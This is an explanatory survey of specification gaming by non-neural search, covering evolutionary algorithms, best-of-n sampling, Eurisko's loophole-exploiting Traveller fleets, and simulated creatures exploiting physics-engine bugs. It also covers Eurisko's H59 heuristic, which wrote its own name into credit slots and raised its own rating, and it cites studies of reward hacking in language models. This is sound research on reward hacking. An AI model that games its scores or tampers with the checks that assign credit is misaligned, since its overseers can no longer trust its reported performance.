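# Loophole finding by evolution, planners and other non-neural search, and whether it shows that gaming is generic

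## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Engineers and scientists often solve problems with a program that generates possible solutions, scores each one and builds on the best. Sometimes the winning solution scores well but is useless, because the scoring had a gap. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that literally meets an objective without producing the outcome its designer intended.

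Much of the recent work on loophole finding concerns neural networks, which are programs built from many simple numerical units whose connection strengths come from training. It focuses especially on networks trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that adjusts a program's behaviour to raise a numerical reward. But the same failures occur with older and simpler methods, including evolutionary algorithms, planners, mathematical optimisers and tools that feed random inputs to software. Victoria Krakovna's 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI* already put evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning under one definition. How much the older cases show depends on the claim they are used to support.

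### A small example

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from people who work with simulated evolution, describes one entry, in which an evolutionary algorithm bred small neural networks that took the board as input and output a move. Their encoding let them choose squares enormously far from the existing play. Networks that opened with such a move won a great many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to reach the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

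The evolutionary algorithm is the search procedure, the method that generates candidates, scores them and uses the scores to choose what to keep or try next. Each network is a candidate, and its wins are its score. The evaluator is everything that produces the score. It includes much more than the rules of tic-tac-toe, since the opponents' memory management also helped decide who won. A network that opens with the far-away move is an exploit, meaning a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator and does not do what its designer wanted. Gaming occurs when a search procedure selects exploits. The term does not imply intention, and these networks had only the board as input.

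A student who cared only about winning might have been content with that entry. Whether a solution is an exploit or just clever depends on what the designer wanted, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to distinguish the two.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, and an evolutionary algorithm implements all three in software. It starts with a population of candidates, often random ones. The evaluator tests each candidate and returns a numerical score, called its fitness, such as the distance a walking robot covers before it falls. The algorithm copies the high scorers and drops most of the rest. It then alters the copies at random, for example by changing a number or an instruction, and many versions also combine parts of two parents. The altered copies become the next generation, and the loop repeats until time runs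 out or the score is high enough. When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called genetic programming.

The algorithm receives only a score from the evaluator, so an honest solution and an exploit with equal scores are equally likely to leave descendants. If small random changes reach the exploit sooner, it fills the population. Lehman and colleagues think this is common, because exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than doing the task. This kind of search has no model of the evaluator or the designer's intention, and doesn't need one to find an exploit. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares reward hacking under different ways of optimising language models and argues that a method's exposure depends on whether it can produce and favour the behaviour, and that it need not represent the defect.

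### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that exploits do not require neural networks or reinforcement learning. One well-documented case that involves neither is enough to establish it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, including evolved creatures and robots trained by reinforcement learning that found similar ways to score as walkers without walking. The paper concludes from such recurring exploits that reward hacking "is not specific to a particular optimization algorithm". The paired cases come from different simulators and tasks, so their similarity supports the weak claim but does not show how two methods would behave when given the same flaw.

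The strong claim is that any strong enough search against an imperfect score finds exploits. A search is stronger when it tries more candidates and makes better use of their scores to choose the next ones. Dario Amodei and colleagues made a more cautious claim in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), taking the spread of cases across domains as a sign that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem". Krakovna and colleagues argue that strength should matter because a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. A slight flaw can therefore be harmless for years until a better algorithm exploits it.

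Wahi has an example small enough to check by hand. A generator produces one of five outputs. The commonest comes up half the time and is worthless. The best has a true quality of 0.9 and comes up 16% of the time. The rarest comes up once in 200 draws and has a true quality of only 0.1, but a defect in the scoring gives it a perfect 1. The search procedure draws $n$ outputs and returns the one with the highest score. If $F_i$ is the total probability of all outputs that score no higher than output $i$, the procedure returns output $i$ with probability $F_i^n - F_{i-1}^n$ (where $F_0 = 0$). The averages then come out as follows:

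| Draws | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight draws, the true quality is more than double that of a single random draw. With a hundred, it is slightly lower than that of a single draw, although the score keeps rising. If the defect affects the most common output instead, quality falls from the second draw onwards.

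Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* traces the better-known wording to Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Taken literally, though, the strong claim is false, because an error can do harm under selection only if it misranks candidates. If the evaluator adds the same constant to every candidate's score, every score is wrong but the ranking is still perfect, and as Wahi points out, no amount of selection will do any harm.

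Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They proved that this almost never holds when the candidates include every stochastic policy, that is, every rule that chooses actions with some probability. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem as saying that, apart from constant rewards, the only unhackable proxy is one equivalent to the true reward. It also restates a companion result that, for a finite set of policies and under a mild technical condition, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Programs of limited length also form a finite set, but the existence of such a proxy does not guarantee that the designer wrote it.

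These theorems address whether a bad trade exists, not how hard a procedure would have to search to find it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to a prediction. It proves that any optimised agent puts too little effort into qualities its evaluation does not cover. But the proof assumes effective optimisation as one of its five axioms, and that assumption is in doubt for a weak search. Strong search does not always end badly either. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that, in the limit of very strong optimisation, the outcome depends on how common very large true values are relative to very large errors. When the large true values are more common, choosing the top scores keeps selecting good candidates. As large errors become relatively more common, the score becomes useless as a guide and then harmful.

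A narrower version of the strong claim still stands. If an evaluator overrates some of the candidates a procedure can generate, more search makes the procedure more likely to select them. This is a claim about how searches behave, so it needs evidence from searches.

### What "non-neural" can mean

The word "non-neural" can refer to several different facts about a case. One is that no candidate contains a neural network. This is true of GenProg, which evolves repairs to faulty computer programs, but not of many of the most famous evolved agents. The tic-tac-toe players were networks, and the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994 had small networks that set the torque at each joint.

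It can also mean that nobody used gradient descent, the standard training method, which works out how a small change to each connection would alter the result and shifts all the connections accordingly. Sims's creatures pass on this count, since variation and selection shaped their networks. So do the large language models in the experiments of Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, although each has up to eight billion parameters. Their evolution strategy makes $N$ copies of the model's parameters $\theta$, adds random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to each copy, scores the copies, and rescales the scores to $Z_n$ so that they average zero. It then moves the model towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt:

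$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and 30 copies per round were enough.

A case that looks gradient-free may have used gradient descent at an earlier stage. *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction* (2026) describes a controller that moves a wall to reduce the drag of a turbulent flow. When the researchers optimised the plain energy saving, the controller settled on a large travelling wave whose length came from the size of the simulated box, a solution that "scores well and controls nothing". Their method uses an evolution strategy to refine the controller, but the starting parameters come from gradient descent.

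Lastly, "non-neural" can mean that nothing learns at all. Wahi's procedure of drawing $n$ outputs and keeping the best carries nothing over from one use to the next, yet it still finds the exploit. Such cases are the most direct evidence against the idea that gaming is a by-product of training. A search can also use a network outside the candidates, in the evaluator or in the step that writes new variations, so each case has to be checked for which ingredient was missing.

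### What an anecdote can prove

Most of the evidence is anecdotal. An anecdote with enough detail proves that an exploit was possible, which is enough to support the weak claim, but it is poor evidence of how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, with no count of the runs in which nothing odd occurred.

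Published cases can also understate how common reward hacking is. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary algorithms has met it, but that they fix it while setting up the experiment and leave it out of the paper. The published record therefore over-represents vivid cases and leaves out most of the dull ones, so the true rate could be almost anything. To measure a rate, researchers have to fix the tasks in advance and count how often gaming occurs, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) does for current language models. The classic evolutionary cases can't be turned into a rate because there is no record of the total number of tasks they came from.

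### Three tests

If exploits come from the score, very different search procedures should find them. Testing this takes more than anecdotes, and one way is to keep the evaluator and change the search procedure. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this test. Liu and colleagues took 32 real regulations with known loopholes, removed the amendments that had later closed them, and built a simulated environment around each. A language model then proposed strategies under four procedures with the same budget of attempts. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes, plain sampling without feedback 53.75%, an evolutionary search 53.44%, and repeated prompting with a growing list of closed loopholes 42.81%. Liu and colleagues stress the lead of reinforcement learning, which also had the highest precision,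 but for the present question it matters more that plain sampling came close. Because the same language model wrote the strategies in all four conditions, the comparison can help show whether finding loopholes depends on reinforcement learning, but not whether it depends on neural networks.

Qiu and colleagues rewarded a language model only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct answer. Under a common reinforcement-learning method, with little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, it sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Under an evolution strategy with no such penalty, they saw no gaming, and the average reward was at least as high, so weaker optimisation can't explain the difference. They suggest that an evolution strategy raises the average score of many slightly altered copies of the model, and that slight variants of a model with an isolated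 exploit seldom score well. They tested one task with four runs per setting, and they present the mechanism as a hypothesis. The result still counts against any version of the strong claim on which the choice of procedure makes no difference.

The converse test is to keep the search procedure and repair the evaluator. In one experiment in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, evolved networks had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison, but the researchers had presented the two in strict alternation. High-scoring networks ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. This stopped working once the researchers randomised the order, so the cause was the order of presentation. But Lehman also describes a cycle in which the experimenter changes the fitness function and a different exploit appears, which then needs its own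 fix. A series of new exploits from one unchanged procedure is better evidence for the strong claim than any single exploit, because it suggests that there were many flaws and the search was finding them.

The remaining test is to look for strong searches that left a flaw unused. Such cases are hard to find because a flaw that no candidate exploits usually goes unnoticed unless someone already knows about it. Liu's regulations had loopholes that were known beforehand, and even the best procedure missed more than a third of them. A defender of the strong claim can always reply that the search was not strong enough. That reply is fair only if strength is measured independently, for example by the number of candidates tried, and the measure is fixed before anyone checks whether the search found the exploit.

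## Eurisko in the Traveller tournament and in its own scoring system

Eurisko was a program that Douglas Lenat, a Stanford researcher, began planning in 1976. It had no neural network. Its knowledge consisted of explicit concepts and rules of thumb, written in the programming language Lisp, and it searched by modifying them and keeping the results that rated well. In 1981 and 1982 it helped Lenat win a war-game tournament with fleets that relied on loopholes in the rules. It once generated a rule that raised its own rating without doing anything useful.

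### Units, agendas and heuristics

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as studying a new concept by first finding examples of it. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on interviews with Lenat, AM progressed from these to arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, the share of new concepts that were worthwhile fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit the newer material, and that the program needed a way to make new ones.

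Eurisko stored every concept, including its heuristics, as a unit, which was a record of about half a page with named slots. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) prints the unit for one weapon in the war game, the energy gun. Its slots hold the classes it belongs to, a pointer to its attack table, the name of its creator, the time of its creation and a number called Worth, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to it. A separate slot, MyWorth, rated how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's own research. It dropped from 500 to 400 after the program spent time on analogies between energy guns and other weapons that yielded little.

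Three nested loops controlled the work. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and each topic had an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. The middle loop took the top task and rated its reasons again. If the task now ranked below the next one, it went back into the list. Otherwise the inner loop ran the relevant heuristics, which could create, change or delete units. Afterwards the program recorded how long the task had taken and what it had produced. A failed task usually went back on the agenda with new tasks that might help it succeed.

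Heuristics were units too, so they could operate on other heuristics. Because one called H12 had succeeded many times, another heuristic led Eurisko to generalise it by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version passed its preliminary relevance test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and generated several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, and another forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only with a certain probability and recorded how it performed. The rule against replacing AND with OR became permanent, along with a variant of one of the others. In this part of the program, the heuristics were the candidates and their Worth was the score.

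### The fleet-design problem

Game Designers' Workshop, the publisher of the science-fiction game Traveller, ran tournaments of a war game called Trillion Credit Squadron. Each entrant had an imaginary budget of a trillion credits to design and build a fleet. More than a hundred pages of rules set the costs and trade-offs, such as armour protecting a ship but making it less agile. Most battles involved so few tactics that the design of the two fleets decided the result.

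Lenat put the number of design parameters at 50 per ship, with about ten possible values each, and a fleet could have up to 100 different ships. Those figures give about $10^{50}$ designs for a single ship and up to $(10^{50})^{100} = 10^{5000}$ for a fleet, so neither systematic search nor random sampling had much chance of success.

The game's designers had already searched for the best fleet by computer, using a detailed model of the game and linear programming, a method that finds the best mix of quantities when costs and limits are proportional to those quantities. The results convinced them that about 20 huge ships were optimal. Most entrants designed similar fleets. So did Lenat, who started Eurisko with 20 large, fairly fast, moderately armoured ships, each with some small weapons and one enormous gun.

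Lenat does not explain why the model missed the winning design. A likely reason is that several of the loopholes depended on thresholds and special cases in the combat rules, which a linear model has to smooth over or leave out. An optimiser can exploit only the flaws in its own evaluator, and the designers had optimised a simplified description of their game. Eurisko's fleets, by contrast, fought simulated battles under Lenat's encoding of the actual rules, for which he added 146 units by hand.

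Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Afterwards Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general design rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against recorded battles. If more than one rule matched the records, it designed new fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept all three but lowered their Worth, and tried a very different design next.

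Changes to the fleets were random at first. As patterns appeared (more ships, more armour, smaller ships), the program turned them into heuristics that steered later changes, so the evolutionary search was increasingly guided by learned rules. The most general of these rules was to choose a solution that was nearly, but not quite, the most extreme. Lenat says little about how much the heuristics helped in the fleet game, but he reports that in a separate simulation of competing animals, evolution made almost no progress with random mutation and progressed quickly with heuristics.

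Eurisko ran through some 10,000 battles before the first tournament, according to Johnson. Lenat reported 1,300 hours of computing on a Xerox 1100, a personal Lisp machine, but he gave that figure after both tournaments. Eurisko's unit for the energy gun is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the first tournament, and a month has only about 720 hours. Lenat sometimes ran several machines at once, so the total must include either their combined hours or work done after the first tournament.

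### The winning fleet and its loopholes

The 1981 tournament took place in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend, with six single-elimination rounds. Lenat entered 96 ships. A hobby magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, printed the fleet that year, and Munn, Clark and colleagues, in *HG Starships*, a 1995 exchange among Traveller players, reproduce a listing of it:

| Class | Number | Tons each | Likely role |
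|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Main battle line |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Fleet tender |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Unclear |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Hitting small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | The "unhittable" ship |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Fighter |

The 75 ships of the main class were slow, heavily armoured and full of small weapons. In Lenat's account of a typical battle, the opponent's 20 ships sank about 15 of his in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. After the second exchange he had 70 ships left and the opponent had 11, and after two more he had 46 and the opponent had 1. Many cheap, tough ships outlasted a few expensive ones, so this part of the plan was not much of a trick.

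Other features depended on oddities in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100 or from 82 to 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to fight at full strength. Most ships also carried a single laser that was useless in combat and served only to absorb damage. Munn and colleagues' explanation is that under the standard rules the defender chose which system in a category a hit destroyed, so a cheap, useless weapon worked as armour.

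Eurisko discovered the unhittable ship by accident. In one simulated battle, a losing fleet had only a tiny, extremely agile lifeboat left, and the enemy failed to hit it round after round. Eurisko made including one such ship a design rule, then began looking for something that could destroy it. It eventually found a slow, unarmoured ship with the best possible guidance computer and one enormous accelerator weapon. Players usually ignored that weapon because it could not damage armoured ships, but it was very easy to aim.

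*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), a companion paper, describes more loopholes. One of Eurisko's heuristics was that if an interesting function takes two inputs of the same kind, it is worth studying what happens when both inputs are the same thing. In arithmetic, this turns addition into doubling. In fleet design, it led to the idea that a fighter could be its own carrier, with just enough transport equipment to reach the battle, where it would throw the equipment away. The rules also required part of the fleet to stay behind as fuel tenders. The same heuristic led to the idea of using warships for this, so that they could change places with damaged ships from the front. The rules allowed such exchanges, but players had only made them in desperation.

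Lenat's second opponent did some calculations and resigned before firing a shot, and the later ones gave up within two rounds. The finalist, like Lenat, had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, so Lenat's main battle line had no great advantage. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave only his small, unhittable ship in front, withdraw and repair the rest, and in effect restart the battle as often as necessary. The finalist had nothing that could hit the small ship, and surrendered.

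Some of these designs would have failed outside the tournament. Kenneth Hagler, one of the players in the 1995 exchange, noticed that no ship in the fleet could make an interstellar jump without its external fuel tanks. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, retreat and wait 30 days until the whole fleet ran out of fuel. A one-off battle did not test for this weakness. Lenat agreed that most of what the program had found concerned the fine details of the rules and applied little to real naval design.

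### New rules and a second win

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless, outlawed the self-transporting fighters, and made it slower for ships to swap places between front and rear. According to Lenat, these changes opened more loopholes than they closed. The new fleet was mostly very fast ships without armour, and it still had no large weapons, although the new rules had made them much cheaper. One ship fired on itself and sank when damaged, because a slow survivor would have lowered the agility of the whole fleet. The final again ended without a shot, this time because of ships with great offensive power and almost no defence.

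Johnson quotes Lenat as saying that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, which in the first year would have been too late to find a winning fleet. But many of the general heuristics from 1981 still applied, including the one about nearly extreme solutions. This pattern of a new exploit after each fix would support the strong claim, but the series is short. The search also had Lenat's help, and the procedure was not the same both times, since Eurisko started the second year with what it had learned in the first.

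### Lenat's share of the work

Each morning, Lenat reviewed the results of Eurisko's overnight run, which took about 12 hours of machine time. He deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. He said the program produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important, while he recognised the importance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of computing time.

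The online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* includes the suggestion that even 40% of the credit is probably too much for Eurisko, since Lenat was promoting his software, and that the program was a tool for calculations too tedious to do by hand. Nobody can settle the percentage now, but Lenat did part of the selecting and welcomed loopholes. We therefore cannot tell from the tournament what the program would have found alone, and the result is weak evidence that a search will game a score when the person running it wants something else.

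Another reason for caution is that, according to Lenat, a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981. Nothing in his account suggests that its owner used a computer search. A human player who read the rules closely could evidently come up with a large fleet of heavily armoured ships with small weapons.

### Doubts about the record

Lenat's papers are the main source for almost everything that happened inside the program, but there are a few independent records of the tournament. The magazine printed the 1981 fleet as the "most unique" entry and, according to Munn and colleagues, did not mention that a computer had helped design it. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a blog post by a wargamer, points out that the United States had three such competitions that year, in California, New Jersey and Wisconsin, with three different winners and no play-off. Lenat won the Californian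 one, so the claim that Eurisko became the top-ranked player in the country needs some qualification. Hobby Pages still thinks Lenat's fleet would have beaten the other two winning fleets, which were conventional.

Parts of the listing do not match the papers. Lenat describes the small defensive ship as having no offensive capability, but in the listing each Wasp has a missile battery. No class has a crew of 101, although the figure for one class is missing. The main class has a crew of 131 and 35 marines. If the marines are part of the 131, 96 people ran the ship, and a hit that cut the crew to 100 would still have left enough people to run it. The crew trick may have been real but used different numbers from those in the paper.

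Much less can be checked about the second tournament, because the 1982 fleet has never turned up. In *CT Only*, a forum thread in which Traveller players compare Lenat's story with the rulebooks, one player objects that the rules contain no provision for a ship to destroy itself, and Pete guesses that a referee allowed it on the day. Another player thinks that the 1981 fleet should never have qualified because of its disposable fuel tanks. A third quotes the printed conditions, which required the squadron to be able to jump a certain distance but not to leave again, and concludes that the fleet was legal. This player also reads Lenat as implying that he, not the program, thought of the tanks. Hobby Pages adds that the printed tournament rules appear to raise the permitted technology level by one each year. Some of the 1982 changes were therefore probably scheduled and had nothing to do with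 Eurisko.

It is also unclear how Lenat's participation ended. He told Johnson that the organisers asked him not to compete again and said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. But in the paper, which he revised in October 1982, he describes the rule changes planned for July 1983 and looks forward to the new challenge. Both accounts could be true if the organisers made their request after that revision.

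Critics had questioned Lenat's reporting before, over AM. He had described that program in informal pseudocode, and Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO* attributes a number of misunderstandings in the later criticism to this. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), ask where the meaning of AM's discoveries lay. Lenat gives part of the answer in his own paper. AM worked by altering short pieces of Lisp, and because Lisp is so close to mathematics, an altered piece often happened to define a sensible mathematical concept. He writes that this makes AM's success look "much more like a fluke". He likewise attributes Eurisko's skill at learning design rules to a good choice of representation, and that choice was largely his.

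For forty years nobody could check any of this against the code. Lenat later said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* finding AM, Eurisko and some Traveller files in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, where a password had protected them while Lenat was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on Medley, a modern revival of Lenat's Lisp system. White_Flame notes that it needed almost no changes. A post on the Traveller forum, *eurisko lives*, says the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller part later. With that part working, someone could start from Lenat's twenty large ships, leave out the morning selection and see which loopholes still appear. Comparing the results with a run that used purely random changes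 would show how much the heuristics contributed.

### H59 and the protected layer

The other episode took place within Eurisko's own scoring system. One of the first heuristics the program generated, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not at first see why it was so good. When he monitored it, he found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's slightly different version, the heuristic only searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its name into the slot that recorded their creator.

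The exploit depended on how Eurisko assigned credit. It raised the Worth of heuristics that produced valuable units, and it identified a unit's creator by reading a slot that any heuristic could write to. H59 received credit for other heuristics' work through this slot, and its Worth kept rising. Eurisko also used Worth, among other criteria, to choose between heuristics, so a high rating could give H59 more chances to run and gain more credit.

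Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code. They could therefore change any check added to confirm that a heuristic had done the work before it received credit. A heuristic would not need to represent the check as an obstacle to disable it. If an alteration happened to disable the check, the heuristics responsible could again receive undeserved credit, and the program would favour them for the same reason it had favoured H59.

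Lenat's solution was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This meant giving up part of his original plan, which was to represent the program's control structure in ordinary units so that Eurisko could improve it. In practice, Eurisko's attempts to do so had always produced bugs. The protection stopped heuristics from rewriting the code in the meta-level, but it could not make the scoring correct, and incorrect scoring can be exploited without being rewritten, as the fleets had exploited the Traveller rules.

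During what Lenat calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, Eurisko created a different heuristic, according to which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it early, which ended the problem. In another order, Eurisko could have deleted a great deal of useful work first. Lenat gives no sign that the heuristic had earned a high Worth, so it is better described as a bug in a self-modifying program than as an exploit.

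### Whose intention the exploits defeated

The fleets scored well in a way that Traveller's designers had not intended, and H59 in a way that Lenat had not intended. The designers wanted a plausible space battle, which the fleets did not produce. Lenat says his goal was to win the tournament, and that it did not matter that the discoveries were loopholes rather than naval insights. For him the unreality of the rules was an advantage, because it left many designs that human players, who reasoned by analogy with real warfare, had not explored.

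Lenat, who built the scoring system and ran the search, wanted Worth to track usefulness, but H59 had a high Worth without being useful. This is a purer case of gaming than the fleets, since nobody was looking for such a rule and nobody welcomed it. The evidence for it is thinner, consisting of a paragraph in Lenat's paper and a retelling by a journalist who had interviewed him, with no published trace of the run. If the account is accurate, it is enough to establish the weak claim, because a program with no neural network and no reinforcement learning selected an exploit against its author's wishes.

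In a third case the program created the flaw itself. Eurisko was designing small electronic circuits on a simulated grid. Lenat describes a heuristic that split definitions made of conditions joined by AND and studied the parts separately. In one definition, the early conditions ensured that a position was inside the grid before the last condition checked its neighbours. Without them, the program treated a cell on the left-hand edge as a neighbour of one on the right-hand edge. This produced a remarkably small memory cell, and Lenat found the bug when he examined it. He kept the design because it would work in three dimensions if built on the surface of a Möbius strip.

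## Evolved creatures and designs that exploited simulated physics

The bug behind Eurisko's tiny memory cell appeared because the program had altered its own definitions. In simulated evolution, the flaws usually exist before the search starts, in a physics simulator or scoring formula that people wrote. Selection is also usually automatic, with no equivalent of Lenat's morning review. Some of the best-known examples come from attempts to evolve simulated animals.

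### Karl Sims's creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims published a system that evolved bodies together with the small networks that moved them. Each body was a set of rectangular blocks connected by joints. A generation typically had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived to breed. A run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 creatures and took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

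The walking score was a creature's average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims had hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further. If a rigid tower of height $H$ topples flat without slipping, its centre moves $H/2$ sideways, an average speed of $H/20$ per second over the ten seconds. So every mutation that made a tower taller raised its score, whereas a leg may achieve nothing until several joints work together.

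Sims changed the trial without changing the score. Before timing began, the simulator ran with no friction and no muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at its lowest height, so tall creatures fell over too early to gain anything. This fix applied only to that trial. When Sims later made pairs of creatures compete for control of a green cube, some grew exceptionally tall and won by falling onto the cube before their opponents could reach it.

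Falling was simulated correctly but wrongly counted as walking. In other experiments, the simulator itself was wrong. Some swimmers reached impossible speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Some jumpers knocked the corners of two of their own parts together, triggering an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. Other creatures grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves, which worked because of a bug in how the simulator conserved momentum. Sims came to expect evolving creatures to exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one.

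### How a twitch gains energy

The twitching swimmers exploited the way the simulator handled time. A simulator divides time into short steps and calculates where everything will be at the end of each one. Sims first used the simplest method, Euler's, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step.

Consider a body part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. It has position $x$ and speed $v$, and the spring gives it an acceleration of $-\omega^2 x$, where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. With a time step of $h$, Euler's method gives

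$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, which in a real spring without friction never changes. If we put the new position and speed into this formula, the cross terms cancel and leave

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

Every step therefore multiplies the energy by a number slightly greater than 1. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, while one that swings ten times a second ends each second with about 51 times the energy it started with.

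Drag can hide the error in slow movements. If the water adds an acceleration of $-cv$, the swing dies away only if $c$ is greater than $h\omega^2$. In the example, a drag of 0.04 per second is enough for the slow swing, but the fast one needs about 4. This is why Euler's method could work well for typical motion, as Lehman and colleagues say it did, and still reward rapid twitching.

Shortening the time step reduces the gain but never removes it. Sims's published system instead uses a Runge-Kutta method, which calculates the forces several times within each step and adjusts the step's length based on an estimate of the error. This presumably fixed the twitching.

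### Two ways to measure a jump

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but a few produced tall, motionless towers whose centres of gravity were high from the start.

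Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height above the ground reached by the block that had started closest to it, so a tower that stood still earned nothing. In the next experiments, some creatures were extremely tall and seemed to jump almost ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. The foot was the block being scored, so the creature scored well without jumping.

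Sims had already used a score that would have given little to either design. It measured the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment, instead of following one block throughout. The tower's base never leaves the ground, and the pole's head is near the floor when its foot is in the air. The two formulas sound almost the same, and Krcah noticed the difference only by watching the evolved designs.

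A new exploit after a fix supports the strong claim, but only modestly here. Both of Krcah's scores rewarded being tall, so the second exploit is more evidence of an incomplete fix to one mistake than of several separate flaws.

### Robots that shrank to blur the simulation

*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes the evolution of robots made of soft cubes. Each place in a grid, normally ten cubes along each side, was either empty or held one of four materials: two kinds of muscle that swelled and shrank in opposite rhythm, a soft filling and a stiff one. The muscles pulsed at a fixed rate, with no brain to control them. A small evolved network determined the body plan by taking the coordinates of each cube and returning a material. Each robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. Each run had 30 robots per generation for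 1,000 generations, or up to 30,000 trials, close to the number in one of Sims's longer runs.

To save computing time, the simulator estimated how short a time step each robot needed. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected the overlap with an upward force, and the added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

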